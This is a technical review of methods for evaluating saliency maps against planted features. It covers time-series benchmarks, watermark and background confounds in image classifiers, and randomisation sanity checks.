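Ismail and colleagues published the first large benchmark of this kind for signals with many channels, such as the readings of several sensors over the same period. They built 70 artificial datasets from seven kinds of background, with 50 channels and 50 time steps in each example. In most of the datasets, they added 1 to a chosen block of values in one class and subtracted 1 in the other, so the second class had a shallow, flat trough across several channels. They trained recurrent, convolutional and Transformer networks, and compared ten saliency methods with a random ranking.

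The methods generally found the right time steps but failed to pick out the right channels within them. When one channel scored highly at some moment, nearly all the others did too, whatever their values. Suppose a ten-step trough appears in 5 of the 50 channels. A map that highlights all 50 channels during those ten steps identifies the time steps perfectly, but only a tenth of what it highlights is informative.

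The choice of network affected the scores more than the choice of saliency method, and many combinations did about as well as the random ranking. For one convolutional network, the gradient map's area under precision and recall was 0.331 when the block was always in the middle and 0.225 when it moved. Ismail and colleagues also proposed a fix that masks each time step and measures how much the whole map changes, does the same for each channel, and multiplies the two results. This raised the gradient's scores to 0.399 and 0.335 but took considerably more computing time. These figures aren't comparable with the AUC-PR values above, because Ismail and colleagues weight precision and recall by the size of the saliency scores.

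Low recall may not mean that the saliency method failed. In the datasets with normal-sized blocks, more than 35 per cent of all values were informative, and Ismail and colleagues point out that a network may not need all of them. A map that highlights only part of the block could therefore be correct.

They also replaced the highest-ranked values with new ones drawn from the background and measured the drop in accuracy. This is easier with artificial data, because the experimenter knows the background distribution and can keep the altered signals realistic. In most cases, the methods that caused the steepest drop had the lowest precision and recall. So a method could find values the network needed without locating the planted block well.

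Most of this trouble concerns signals with several channels. When Ismail and colleagues rearranged the same data into one long channel, the convolutional network's maps became readable again. They conclude that saliency maps are accurate when the input has only a time axis, but they show only a handful of maps and leave open why this happens. The result is mildly encouraging for a trough in a single channel. It also suggests that good scores on such a trough are weak evidence that the maps would be accurate for a heart recording with twelve leads.

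### Features that don't stand out

A method could find a trough of −3 in noise with a standard deviation of 1 simply by highlighting unusual values. *ShapeX* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier benchmarks, including SeqComb and FreqShapes, and traces their design to experiments that injected conspicuous shortcuts into data to see whether networks would use them. In FreqShapes and similar datasets, the planted segments have far larger amplitudes than the rest of the signal. According to *ShapeX*, such tests mainly reward methods that highlight extreme values. In a heart recording, by contrast, the waves that distinguish two conditions need not be higher than their surroundings.

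*ShapeX* therefore introduces four datasets, each with 10,000 signals for training and 2,000 for testing, all 800 steps long. The planted features are short recurring patterns, or motifs. The class depends on the number of motifs in two datasets and on the type of motif in the other two. In each pair, one dataset has motifs with the same amplitude as the baseline wave, and the other has motifs that are much higher.

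The paper tests its own saliency method, also called ShapeX, on these datasets. The method learns a few short patterns and finds the stretches of a signal that match them. It then replaces different combinations of these stretches with straight lines and uses Shapley values to divide the change in the network's output among the stretches.

The table shows the raw AUC-PR for a Transformer before the slash and for a convolutional network after it. Dynamask learns which steps of a signal it can overwrite without changing the output. WinIT removes windows of time, and CoRTX is a fast approximation of Shapley values. TimeX trains a second, more readable network to imitate the first, and TimeX++ is a later version of TimeX.

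| Method | Number of motifs, equal amplitude | Number of motifs, higher amplitude | Type of motif, equal amplitude | Type of motif, higher amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.36 / 0.34 | 0.44 / 0.41 | 0.15 / 0.34 | 0.31 / 0.35 |
| Dynamask | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.40 | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.26 / 0.33 |
| WinIT | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.13 |
| CoRTX | 0.48 / – | 0.62 / – | 0.19 / – | 0.24 / – |
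| TimeX | 0.37 / 0.26 | 0.44 / 0.31 | 0.25 / 0.14 | 0.38 / 0.23 |
| TimeX++ | 0.37 / 0.32 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.12 | 0.39 / 0.12 |
| ShapeX | 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.61 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.68 |

With the Transformer, nearly every method does better when the motifs are higher. *ShapeX* singles out TimeX and TimeX++ and takes their results as a sign that they tend to mistake outliers for important features. The results with the convolutional network fit this explanation less well. There, TimeX++ scores 0.32 on the number of motifs when the amplitudes are equal and only 0.20 when the motifs are higher. The scores for integrated gradients hardly change with amplitude in the two datasets based on type. The ShapeX method's own score for the number of motifs also falls, from about 0.81 when the motifs are higher to between 0.62 and 0.64 when the amplitudes are equal.

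The type of network seems to matter at least as much as the amplitude. For the motif type with equal amplitude, integrated gradients scores 0.15 on the Transformer and 0.34 on the convolutional network, though the signals and masks are the same. The method may work less well on Transformers, or the Transformer may rely on something other than the full motif, in which case its maps should look different. A score against a planted mask can't show which explanation is right.

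Another difficulty is that these scores aren't corrected for chance. If the motifs that decide the class filled 100 of the 800 steps, a random map would score about 0.125, and the several results around 0.15 would be barely better than chance. The maps also vary in sharpness. On the higher-amplitude type of motif, TimeX has an AUP of 0.89 and an AUR of only 0.15 with the Transformer, so what it highlights strongly is nearly always inside a motif, but it highlights very little.

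ShapeX comes out well ahead in AUC-PR on all four datasets. However, the same people designed the method and the datasets, and the datasets consist of the kind of short patterns the method looks for. ShapeX also learns its patterns from the signals and their true class labels, without running the network it is supposed to explain. It uses the network only afterwards, to decide how much credit each matching stretch deserves. Part of the high score may therefore reflect how well ShapeX finds the feature that separates the classes in the data, whether or not the network relies on that feature.

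One of the paper's experiments suggests that this part could be large. On heart recordings with expert annotations, the full method had an AUC-PR of 0.72. A version that used the pattern matches directly as the map, without using the classifier, reached 0.70, though its AUR fell from 0.70 to 0.38. The annotations were not planted features, but the comparison shows that a map can agree closely with a mask while containing no information about the network.

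### The same motifs in different surroundings

Zhang and colleagues built on ShapeX. They argue that the same local pattern can mean different things in different signals, much as a rapid heartbeat means something different during exercise than at rest. Their method, CoLaX, therefore summarises the whole signal and uses the summary to adjust the weight of each local pattern. As in ShapeX, the network's outputs then determine how much credit each stretch of the signal gets.

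Zhang and colleagues used the same four datasets with a Transformer. CoLaX scored 0.93 on the number of motifs with equal amplitude and 0.98 with higher amplitude, and it averaged 0.89 over all four datasets. Its lead was much smaller on the heart recordings, where it had an AUC-PR of 0.74 against 0.72 for ShapeX, and ShapeX had the higher AUP and AUR. The scores Zhang and colleagues give for the older methods match those in *ShapeX* after rounding, so they aren't independent evidence of how those methods perform.

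The two papers also give different explanations for the low scores of TimeX and TimeX++ on the equal-amplitude datasets. *ShapeX* attributes them to amplitude. Zhang and colleagues say the cause is that these datasets contain identical patterns in different contexts. Both explanations could be partly right, and separating them would require datasets that vary amplitude and context independently.

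Zhang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their method to see which mattered. Without the summary of the whole signal, the score for the number of motifs with equal amplitude fell from 0.93 to 0.29. With random local patterns in place of the learned ones, it fell only to 0.89. This is odd for a method whose explanations are supposed to rest on local patterns, and it suggests that much of the success on this dataset comes from elsewhere. On the higher-amplitude version, random patterns lowered the score more (from 0.98 to 0.81) than removing the summary did (from 0.98 to 0.90).

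They also tried a harder test with two channels and four classes, where the combination of motifs across the channels determined the class. Multichannel versions of CoLaX and ShapeX scored 0.54 and 0.49, while TimeX++ scored 0.30 and TimeX 0.23. The methods ranked much as they did with one channel, but the best score was far lower. Ismail and colleagues had found a similar difficulty with different methods six years earlier.

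Both papers test their authors' own methods, and neither gives a good reason to choose one of the older methods over the rest. Among the older methods, CoRTX does best on the number of motifs with equal amplitude, TimeX++ on the number with higher amplitude, and integrated gradients on the type of motif when the network is convolutional. These results don't show which method to trust for explaining a new network.

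### Planted delays and forced masks in forecasting

In forecasting, an experimenter can make certain time steps important without giving them a visible shape. Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025), in *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention*, made eight datasets in which the target value depends on chosen channels at chosen delays. In one, the important values lie 71 to 77 steps in the past. Those steps look ordinary in the input, so a method that merely highlights extreme values has no advantage. This design addresses the criticism in *ShapeX* more completely than using equal amplitudes does.

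However, it does not randomize the position. In most of these datasets, the important delays are the same for every example, so a map that always highlighted steps 71 to 77 would match the mask perfectly without depending on the input. Delibasoglu and Heintz designed the datasets to test their own forecasting network, which produces its saliency map from attention weights as it makes the forecast.

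Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, instead use a network that limits how much of its input it can use. The network first removes the average level, the scale and a learned daily cycle from each channel of the input. It then divides what remains into patches of 12 steps, and a set of gates passes only some of them to the part that makes the forecast. The list of open gates is the saliency map. During training, a penalty keeps the share of open gates near a level that the user sets.

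To test the gates on real data, Zheng and colleagues measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency, both as shifts in the forecast, and subtract the second from the first. They replace whatever they remove with the expected daily cycle. Each method may select only as much of the input as the gates leave open, between 14 and 20 per cent. Without this limit, a map could pass both tests trivially by selecting everything. When they removed the penalty, all the gates opened and the score rose to a perfect but meaningless 1.0. A saliency map that covers the whole signal also has trivially perfect recall.

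On hourly data from an electricity transformer, the gates scored 0.95, occlusion 0.82, integrated gradients 0.57 and a random selection −0.68. On weather data, the gates scored 0.85, barely ahead of the 0.84 for a simple linear forecaster explained by its own weights. Zheng and colleagues were again testing their own method, and the comparison probably favours it. They applied occlusion and integrated gradients to a network trained to rely on few patches, and they had to soften the network for integrated gradients because no gradient passes through a gate that is either open or shut.

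Even in a network designed to show which patches it uses, a patch with a closed gate can affect the forecast while the map leaves it blank. The network computes the average level and the scale from the whole input, so a deep trough in a closed patch still shifts both. The part of the network that sets the gates also reads every patch, so a trough could affect the forecast by changing which other patches get through. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the first point by guaranteeing faithfulness only for a given level, scale and cycle.

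## Maps that follow conspicuous shape instead of what was learned

As *ShapeX* points out, a map can match a mask just by highlighting extreme values, and a trough is often the most extreme part of its signal. Scoring a map made without a network shows how much of a score comes from the signal alone.

### Comparison maps without a network

One such map ranks the time steps by their distance from the signal's mean, x̄:

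dᵢ = |xᵢ − x̄|

Ranking a signal's steps by their distance from the mean, without using the network, gives an AUC-PR of 1 if every step of the trough lies further from the mean than every other step. A perfect score on such signals is therefore no evidence that a saliency map shows anything about the network.

In the 100-step signals with a trough of −3, some noisy background steps outrank parts of the trough, so the AUC-PR is about 0.76, compared with 0.10 for chance. With a trough of −6, it is above 0.99. Someone who knows that the feature is a dip can instead rank the steps from lowest value to highest, which gives about 0.9 for the shallower trough. The averager's gradient × input map produces the same ranking, so it had the same score. A trained network's map with an AUC-PR of 0.85 would look good but score lower than sorting the values.

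A second comparison map marks sharp changes in the signal using |xᵢ₋₁ − 2xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁|, the counterpart of the Laplace filter used on images. For the flat-bottomed trough (0, 0, −4, −4, −4, 0, 0), it gives 4 at steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 and zero elsewhere. The gradient map of the network that responded only to slopes had exactly this outline. Since the filter uses only the signal, a map that highlights the flanks isn't safe evidence of what a network learned either.

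*READ* (2026), which tests saliency methods on video, includes a comparison map that ignores the input and always marks the centre of the picture. It still gets substantial localisation scores because the labelled objects tend to be near the centre. Planting a trough at random positions removes this advantage, but a map that highlights the deepest part of the signal could still score well, whatever the network learned.

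### Watermarks that mattered and watermarks that didn't

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the saliency maps of trained networks follow what the networks learned or only what stands out. It revisits a well-known 2019 demonstration by Lapuschkin and colleagues, in which a saliency map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class of images. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded from the map that the network relied on the watermark, but the map might have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not relied on it.

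Clark and colleagues made three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the class-linked version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top. In the balanced version, half of each class had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class. The third version had no watermarks. The team trained convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starts.

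They set out five hypotheses. If importance follows information about the class, the watermark should get far more importance from the class-linked networks than from the others. If it follows suppression, the balanced networks should also give the watermark high importance, because they may need to cancel its effect on the picture underneath. If it follows novelty, the watermark's importance should be high only for networks trained without watermarks. If it follows salience, the watermark should get high importance whenever it appears in the test image, however the network was trained. The fifth hypothesis was that importance has some other cause or a mixture of causes.

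Before looking at the maps, they checked that the class-linked networks had learned to use the watermark. The table shows the networks' AUC-ROC for telling cats from dogs.

| Training images | Tested on class-linked images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

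The class-linked networks did best when the watermark was a reliable clue and much worse when it wasn't, so they relied on it. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then compared the maps of the same test images with and without the watermark. Their measure, the relative importance on the watermark (RIW), is the average absolute score inside the watermarked area divided by the average over the whole image. RIW equals relevance mass accuracy divided by the share of the image that the watermark covers, so a value of 1 means the watermarked area has only average importance.

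They tested five methods. Deconvolution is a variant of the gradient map that treats ReLU units differently. Gradient SHAP is related to integrated gradients, and they used a reference of zeros for it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score backwards, layer by layer, and they tried two of its rules. The table gives the RIW on watermarked images, averaged over cats and dogs, and the share of the variation in RIW (R²) that two factors explain.

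| Map | RIW, class-linked networks | RIW, balanced networks | RIW, networks trained without watermarks | R² for presence in the test image | R² for class-linked or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
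| LRP, αβ rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Laplace filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.39 | 0 |
| The image itself | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.51 | 0 |

On images without the watermark, RIW was between about 1.0 and 1.2 for every method and kind of training. The watermark's presence therefore explained about half or more of the variation, while its usefulness as a clue to the class in training explained almost none. The Laplace filter, which doesn't use a network, gave the watermark about as much importance as most of the methods did. Clark and colleagues conclude that the watermark's importance in the maps comes mainly from its salience.

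This result makes a single map hard to interpret, because an RIW of 1.8 from a network that relied on the watermark can't be told apart from 1.7 from one that had no reason to. But the low R² also understates the effect of learning, because the large difference between images with and without a watermark accounts for most of the variation. With the αβ rule of LRP, adding the watermark raised RIW by 1.02 for the class-linked networks and by 0.72 for the balanced ones, a difference of about 40 per cent. With integrated gradients, the corresponding difference was only about 14 per cent. The maps therefore contained some information about what the networks had learned, but detecting it requires comparison with a second network.

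Every method assigned the watermark the most importance in the networks trained without watermarks, and Clark and colleagues accept that novelty plays some part. These networks also did worse when watermarks appeared in the test images, so their output did depend on the watermark to some extent. A map that highlighted it was therefore not necessarily unfaithful. It would mislead only a reader who took the highlight to mean that the network had learned to use the watermark as a clue. Clark and colleagues measure whether importance follows information about the class, rather than the output's dependence on the input.

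### Bright pixels and low values

The watermark is both bright and full of sharp edges. To separate the effects of brightness and edges, Clark and colleagues retrained all the networks with inverted pixel values, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The pictures were the same and the networks were just as accurate. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still gave the watermark extra importance, but with Gradient SHAP and the ε rule, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. Integrated gradients also lowered it, except in the networks trained without watermarks, where there was no visible shift.

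Those three methods apparently responded to the size of the pixel values, not to how conspicuous the watermark was. This again reflects their dependence on the reference input. A reference of zeros is a black image in one encoding and a white one in the other, and a bright watermark is far from black but close to white. Clark and colleagues used the default settings throughout, so their experiment doesn't show how much a better reference would have helped.

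A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, coded by hue, lightness and saturation. In the class-linked version, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. Networks trained on these relied heavily on lightness, and their AUC-ROC dropped from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images. Darkness was as useful as lightness for identifying the class, but every method except Deconvolution gave the lightness channel more importance in light pictures and less in dark ones. The same happened for networks trained on balanced or unaltered pictures. Deconvolution came closer to the desired result because it raised the importance of lightness in both dark and light pictures, and only for the class-linked networks.

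### What carries over to signals

The same arithmetic applies here, since gradient × input and integrated gradients from zero both multiply by the input value. If each signal has a mean of zero, that value is the signed distance from the mean, so both methods already include the first comparison map. The recording that sits 5 higher is similar to the inverted pictures, because its gradient × input peak moved from the trough to the shoulders.

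A trough may be even more conspicuous than the watermark was. In signals with a trough of −3, points inside the trough are about 2.6 times as far from the mean as the average point in the signal. For the watermark, the ratio in the raw image was 1.4.

It is less certain how trained networks behave on signals. Clark and colleagues used one simple kind of image network and didn't test the plain gradient, occlusion, the class activation map or Grad-CAM. Their pictures also still contained the animals, which gave the networks plenty of evidence besides the watermarks, while a signal with one planted trough may contain no other evidence. A trough that is the only clue might outscore an equally deep trough that means nothing by a wider margin than in the watermark tests.

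Some other experiments have found that attribution does follow reliance. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in a growing share of the dog pictures in a training set. As the share rose, the networks relied on the patch more, and a larger part of the most salient pixels fell inside it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) similarly varied the strength of a shortcut. As the networks came to prefer the shortcut, its method attributed less to the real content of the pictures. That attribution correlated with accuracy without the shortcut at 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. None of the three versions of a competing method followed reliance reliably. Both papers tested methods of their own, and *Hide and Seek* assigns importance to concepts, not to single inputs. These results suggest that the problem isn't universal, but they don't show that the five methods Clark and colleagues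 tested are reliable.

The closest experiment with signals is in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026). It compares sound classifiers trained with and without an unrelated sound that accompanied one class, such as laughter with applause. For four of the five pairs, removing the extra sound significantly lowered the performance of the networks trained with it. For the fifth, a dog with a ticking clock, removing the clock made no significant difference, although it had been just as available as a clue, and the paper uses this pair as a negative control. The same comparison would be useful for troughs, because a map that highlights a clue the network did not use is clearly wrong.

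### Randomised weights and shuffled labels

The worry that saliency maps mostly reproduce the input is older than these experiments. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, which needs neither a network nor training data, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces the learned weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the maps before and after. The second shuffles the training labels, trains another network until it fits more than 95 per cent of them, which it can do only by memorising, and compares its maps with those of the original network. If a map hardly changes in either test, it can't be explaining what the original network learned.

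Replacing the network's learned weights with random ones changed the gradient map and Grad-CAM but not guided backpropagation, a gradient map that drops negative contributions at every ReLU on the way back. Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of the absolute scores stayed similar. But the signs changed, and the correlation between the signed rankings fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

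The signal's outline survives because gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the input. If an untrained network's derivatives are random and equally large on average at every step, gradient × input puts about 30 per cent of its total on the ten trough steps for the signals with a trough of −3. That is three times the share expected by chance, and the same as the averager's relevance mass accuracy.

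The plain gradient contains no such factor, but it can still mark a trough when the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one small filter, a ReLU and a final sum. The gradient at a point depends only on which nearby filter positions are active, and that pattern is the same throughout a flat area and changes at an edge.

For example, suppose a signal has shoulders at 1 and a four-step trough at −1, and the filter has the arbitrary weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.1). The size of the gradient is 0.4 along the left shoulder, then 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0 in the trough. It is 0.8 and 0.3 on the first two steps after the trough, and 0.4 from there on. The gradient is largest at the rising flank, even though the network is untrained.

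### What the randomisation test can't settle

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit and a trained network should, so similar maps from the two networks could both be right. The same holds for a signal that contains only noise and a trough.

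They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of its input. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group of classes determined the label. In their examples, the gradient map and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for an untrained one. Guided backpropagation therefore passed this test, although it had failed the original one.

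This seems to conflict with Clark and colleagues, who found that maps highlight an uninformative watermark almost as much as an informative one. But the two studies used different methods and tasks. The espresso and the baboon were side by side, while the watermark covered part of the picture and could interfere with the evidence underneath. Yona and Greenfeld also relied on example maps and a network with an accuracy of about 0.77. Applying all of these methods to both designs could resolve the apparent conflict.

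Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) also argue, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that ranking methods by this test favors the noisier ones. The usual similarity measure depends on the covariance between the two maps, which is about zero when both are pure noise, so noise gets close to the best possible result. Gradients of deep networks tend to be noisy, so they benefit from this.

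Binder and colleagues' second objection is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to part of the input, the layers above can't either, and a faithful map should leave that part blank both before and after randomisation. If a trained first layer responds only to dips, for example, the map would stay on the trough even when the upper layers are random. Binder and colleagues also tested the methods by covering parts of the image and measuring the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several kinds of LRP did better on this test than gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse in the randomisation test.

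Researchers now mostly treat the test as a minimum requirement. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents it as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) adds that failing the test doesn't prove a method is insensitive to the weights in general, since the failure may be specific to one combination of method, network and task.

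The test is still in regular use. *FedXCrop* (2026), on detecting crop disease, applied it to 40 images. With random weights in the final classifier, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and cautions readers about its higher score for pointing at lesions. In *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), which identifies trees by their bark, random weights in the top layers made the Grad-CAM maps almost uniform. A map that passes the test depends at least partly on the learned weights, but many unfaithful maps would also pass.

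### Sensitivity that is built in

In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) describe a case where two saliency maps look equally good but only one reflects what the network learned to rely on. They added a fixed rule, based on Conway's Game of Life, to several kinds of network. The rule adjusts each unit's output according to the activity around it in the layer below. It has no learned weights, but the gradient can pass through it on the way back to the input, so it can still shape a saliency map.

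With this rule, the gradient maps of handwritten digits mainly highlighted the digit in both a convolutional and a fully connected network. Cohen and Gilmore replaced pixels with random noise to see which ones the networks needed. Noise on the digit lowered the convolutional network's accuracy to 60.5 per cent, while noise on the same number of background pixels left it at 96.3 per cent. When they blocked the gradient's path through the fixed rule, the map concentrated on the digit even more, so its highlight came from the learned part of the network.

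The fully connected network gave the opposite result. Noise on the background lowered accuracy more (to 79.8 per cent) than noise on the digit (to 85.3 per cent). Blocking the path through the rule removed practically all of the gradient, so the map had come from the rule. The map highlighted the digit because the rule is most sensitive near the strokes.

In their ordinary convolutional network with random weights, the gradient was about 12 times as large per pixel on the digit as off it. After training, the ratio was only about 3, so a reader who judged the maps by how well they matched the digit would have preferred the untrained network. The networks are small and the pictures simple, and random noise on a black background is unlike anything in the training data. But the pictures resemble the signals with a single trough in that nearly everything except the feature is empty.

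### Controls for a trough

The easiest control for a trough is an untrained network. This means computing the same map on the same signals for several copies of the network with random weights, and scoring each map against the same mask. If the trained network's map has an AUC-PR of 0.90 and the untrained ones average 0.85, most of the match comes from the signal and the architecture. Yona and Greenfeld's argument implies that the score is then weak evidence that the trained network's map is right, though the map may still be right. Comparing the signed maps is also useful, since taking absolute values hides changes of sign.

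A network trained on shuffled labels is a stricter comparison, because training has changed its weights but taught it nothing about the classes. Its accuracy on new signals should be close to chance. If its maps still highlight the trough, the highlight needs some explanation other than the difference between the classes. The network may really depend on the trough, since the trough's exact position and the noise inside it help the network memorise a signal. A small network may also fail to memorise the labels, which would make it little better as a comparison than an untrained network.

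With either control, the trough is still the only conspicuous thing in the signal. Changing that requires adding a second, equally deep trough that carries no information about the class. The two troughs need different shapes so that the network can distinguish the informative one. For example, every signal could contain a pointed trough and a flat-bottomed one, each 10 steps wide and 3 deep, at random positions. Each trough has one steep flank and one gentle flank, and the steep side is chosen at random, independently for each trough. The class depends only on which side of the pointed trough is steep.

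Reversing a trough changes only the order of its values, so neither the averager nor any network that uses only depth can classify these signals. A map that marks both troughs equally has an AUC-PR of about 0.5 against a mask on the pointed one, but would have had a perfect score if the signal had only one trough. This goes further than the equal amplitudes in *ShapeX*, because the signal now contains a second feature as conspicuous as the one that matters.

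The flat-bottomed trough should be in the training signals too. Otherwise it would be new to the network, and Clark and colleagues found that importance was highest for watermarks the networks had never seen. Even with the trough in the training signals, a faithful map may still highlight it, because the network has to distinguish the two troughs somehow, and changing the flat-bottomed one into a pointed one could well change the output.

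A second network, trained on the same signals but with labels that depend on the flat-bottomed trough, can show how much of the highlight depends on learning. Yona and Greenfeld similarly trained one network to recognise a digit and another to recognise a shape added to the same kind of picture. On the same test signal, the highlight should move from one trough to the other when the network changes. A comparison map that uses only the signal can't change with the network, and any part of the highlight that doesn't move comes from something the two networks share, such as the signal's shape or the architecture.

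A few well-chosen plots could easily mislead, so the two networks need to be compared on many signals. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance for differently trained networks, and uses permutation tests to check whether the rankings differ over a whole dataset. With signals, each trough could be a block, and the test would be on how much its share of the total importance changes between the two networks.

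## Why the planted location may not be what the network uses

A mask marks where the experimenter put the trough, but even a mask that describes the data correctly may not show what the network uses. The network may use a second feature that separates the classes just as well, or a property such as frequency, which has no position in the signal. It may also need inputs that carry no information about the class.

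### Two cues for one class

Suppose that class B signals have a deep trough and also sit slightly higher than class A signals, because the program that generated them added a constant offset to one class by mistake. Let u be the depth of the trough and v the level of the recording, both rescaled so that they equal +1 in class B and −1 in class A. Now consider the networks

S = αu + (1 − α)v

with α anywhere between 0 and 1. Since u and v are always equal, all of these networks give the same output for every signal in the dataset. They are all perfectly accurate, and more data of the same kind would never tell them apart.

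Their maps should differ, though. A faithful map assigns a share α of the importance to the trough and the rest to the offset. If the network uses only the offset, a faithful map scores 0 against a mask on the trough, while a method that ignores the network and always highlights the trough scores 1.

High accuracy is the usual safeguard, but it doesn't show which part of a planted feature the network uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses a dataset of circles, squares and triangles drawn over busy backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Because the backgrounds don't predict the shape and the networks are about 99 per cent accurate, the paper concludes that the shapes drive the classification and that any importance on the background is definitely an error. This reasoning rules out a background that gives away the class, but it is less convincing about the shapes themselves.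 The mask covers the whole object, while a single corner might be enough to tell a square from a circle. If the network used only that corner, a map that highlighted only the corner would be correct but look incomplete.

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) examined this problem in graph neural networks, which work on data made of nodes and links, such as molecules. According to *GraphFramEx* (2022), a later evaluation framework, the study compared five explanation methods, including the plain gradient, occlusion and integrated gradients, on networks with accuracies from 0.81 to 1.00.

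*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) raises objections of this kind, which amount to three conditions for a fair comparison. First, the network has to rely on the planted explanation, because otherwise there is no reason to expect a map to match it. Second, the network has to predict well, since a weak one may use an entirely different rationale even when only one correct explanation exists. Third, a trivial guess, such as a random choice of nodes or links, should not be enough to find the correct explanation.

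The offset breaks the first condition for the trough. The averager, at 93 per cent, breaks the second mildly, and a trough that anyone can find by sorting the values breaks the third. The experimenter also can't know that the first condition holds without already knowing what the network relies on, which the map was supposed to show. The practical course is to test separately whether the network relies on the trough before scoring any maps.

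Test data can separate two cues that occur together in training. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) puts pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and adds a shortcut: a coloured patch, a background typical of the class, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matches the class in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the training pictures. One test set keeps the same rate. Another assigns the shortcut at random, so with ten classes it matches in only 10 per cent of cases. For the trough, the equivalent would be a test set in which the offset is random.

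Accuracy on such a test set can miss a network's partial reliance on the offset. With a random offset, the network with α = 0.4 falls to 50 per cent, because it is wrong whenever the offset disagrees with the trough. The network with α = 0.6 stays at 100 per cent, even though the offset supplies 40 per cent of its output. *Noise or Signal* (2020) measures reliance on image backgrounds by the difference in accuracy between pictures with matching and random backgrounds. For the network with α = 0.6, that difference would be zero, and one might wrongly conclude that the network ignores the offset.

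The raw output is more informative than accuracy. When the cues conflict, a class B trough gives an output of 2α − 1 instead of 1, and the size of this drop shows how much the offset contributes. For α = 0.6, the output falls to 0.2. Noise in the signals would make accuracy change more gradually with α, but the output would still be the finer measure.

### Traffic signs with and without matching backgrounds

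In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) rendered realistic pictures of German traffic signs from 82 classes, making the background a redundant cue in some datasets but not in others. In the correlated datasets, each sign appears in its most likely surroundings, so a wildlife warning appears in the countryside and a warning of children in a town. In the uncorrelated datasets, the surroundings are random. Each kind has three versions that differ in how much the camera angle varies, which makes six datasets of 41,000 training and 49,200 test pictures.

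They trained three architectures on each dataset and computed two maps, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by blanking out combinations of regions, here squares of 32 by 32 pixels. They scored each map by the share of its positive importance that falls on the sign. They used the same pictures for every network, all with correlated backgrounds and a frontal view, so any difference between the maps comes from training.

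The table gives the scores for the networks trained on frontal views.

| Network | Kernel SHAP, random backgrounds in training | Kernel SHAP, matching backgrounds in training | Grad-CAM, random backgrounds in training | Grad-CAM, matching backgrounds in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

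Across all the camera angles, training with matching backgrounds moved importance away from the sign in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP and seven of nine with Grad-CAM. The changes with Kernel SHAP were small, at most 0.026, while the largest with Grad-CAM was 0.13.

The background was a useful cue. Networks trained on pictures with matching backgrounds did better on such pictures in every comparison (permutation test, p = 0.0001). Sielemann and colleagues conclude that importance on the background does not by itself indicate a bad classifier. They also report that accuracy was nearly always lowest for networks trained on matching backgrounds and tested on random ones.

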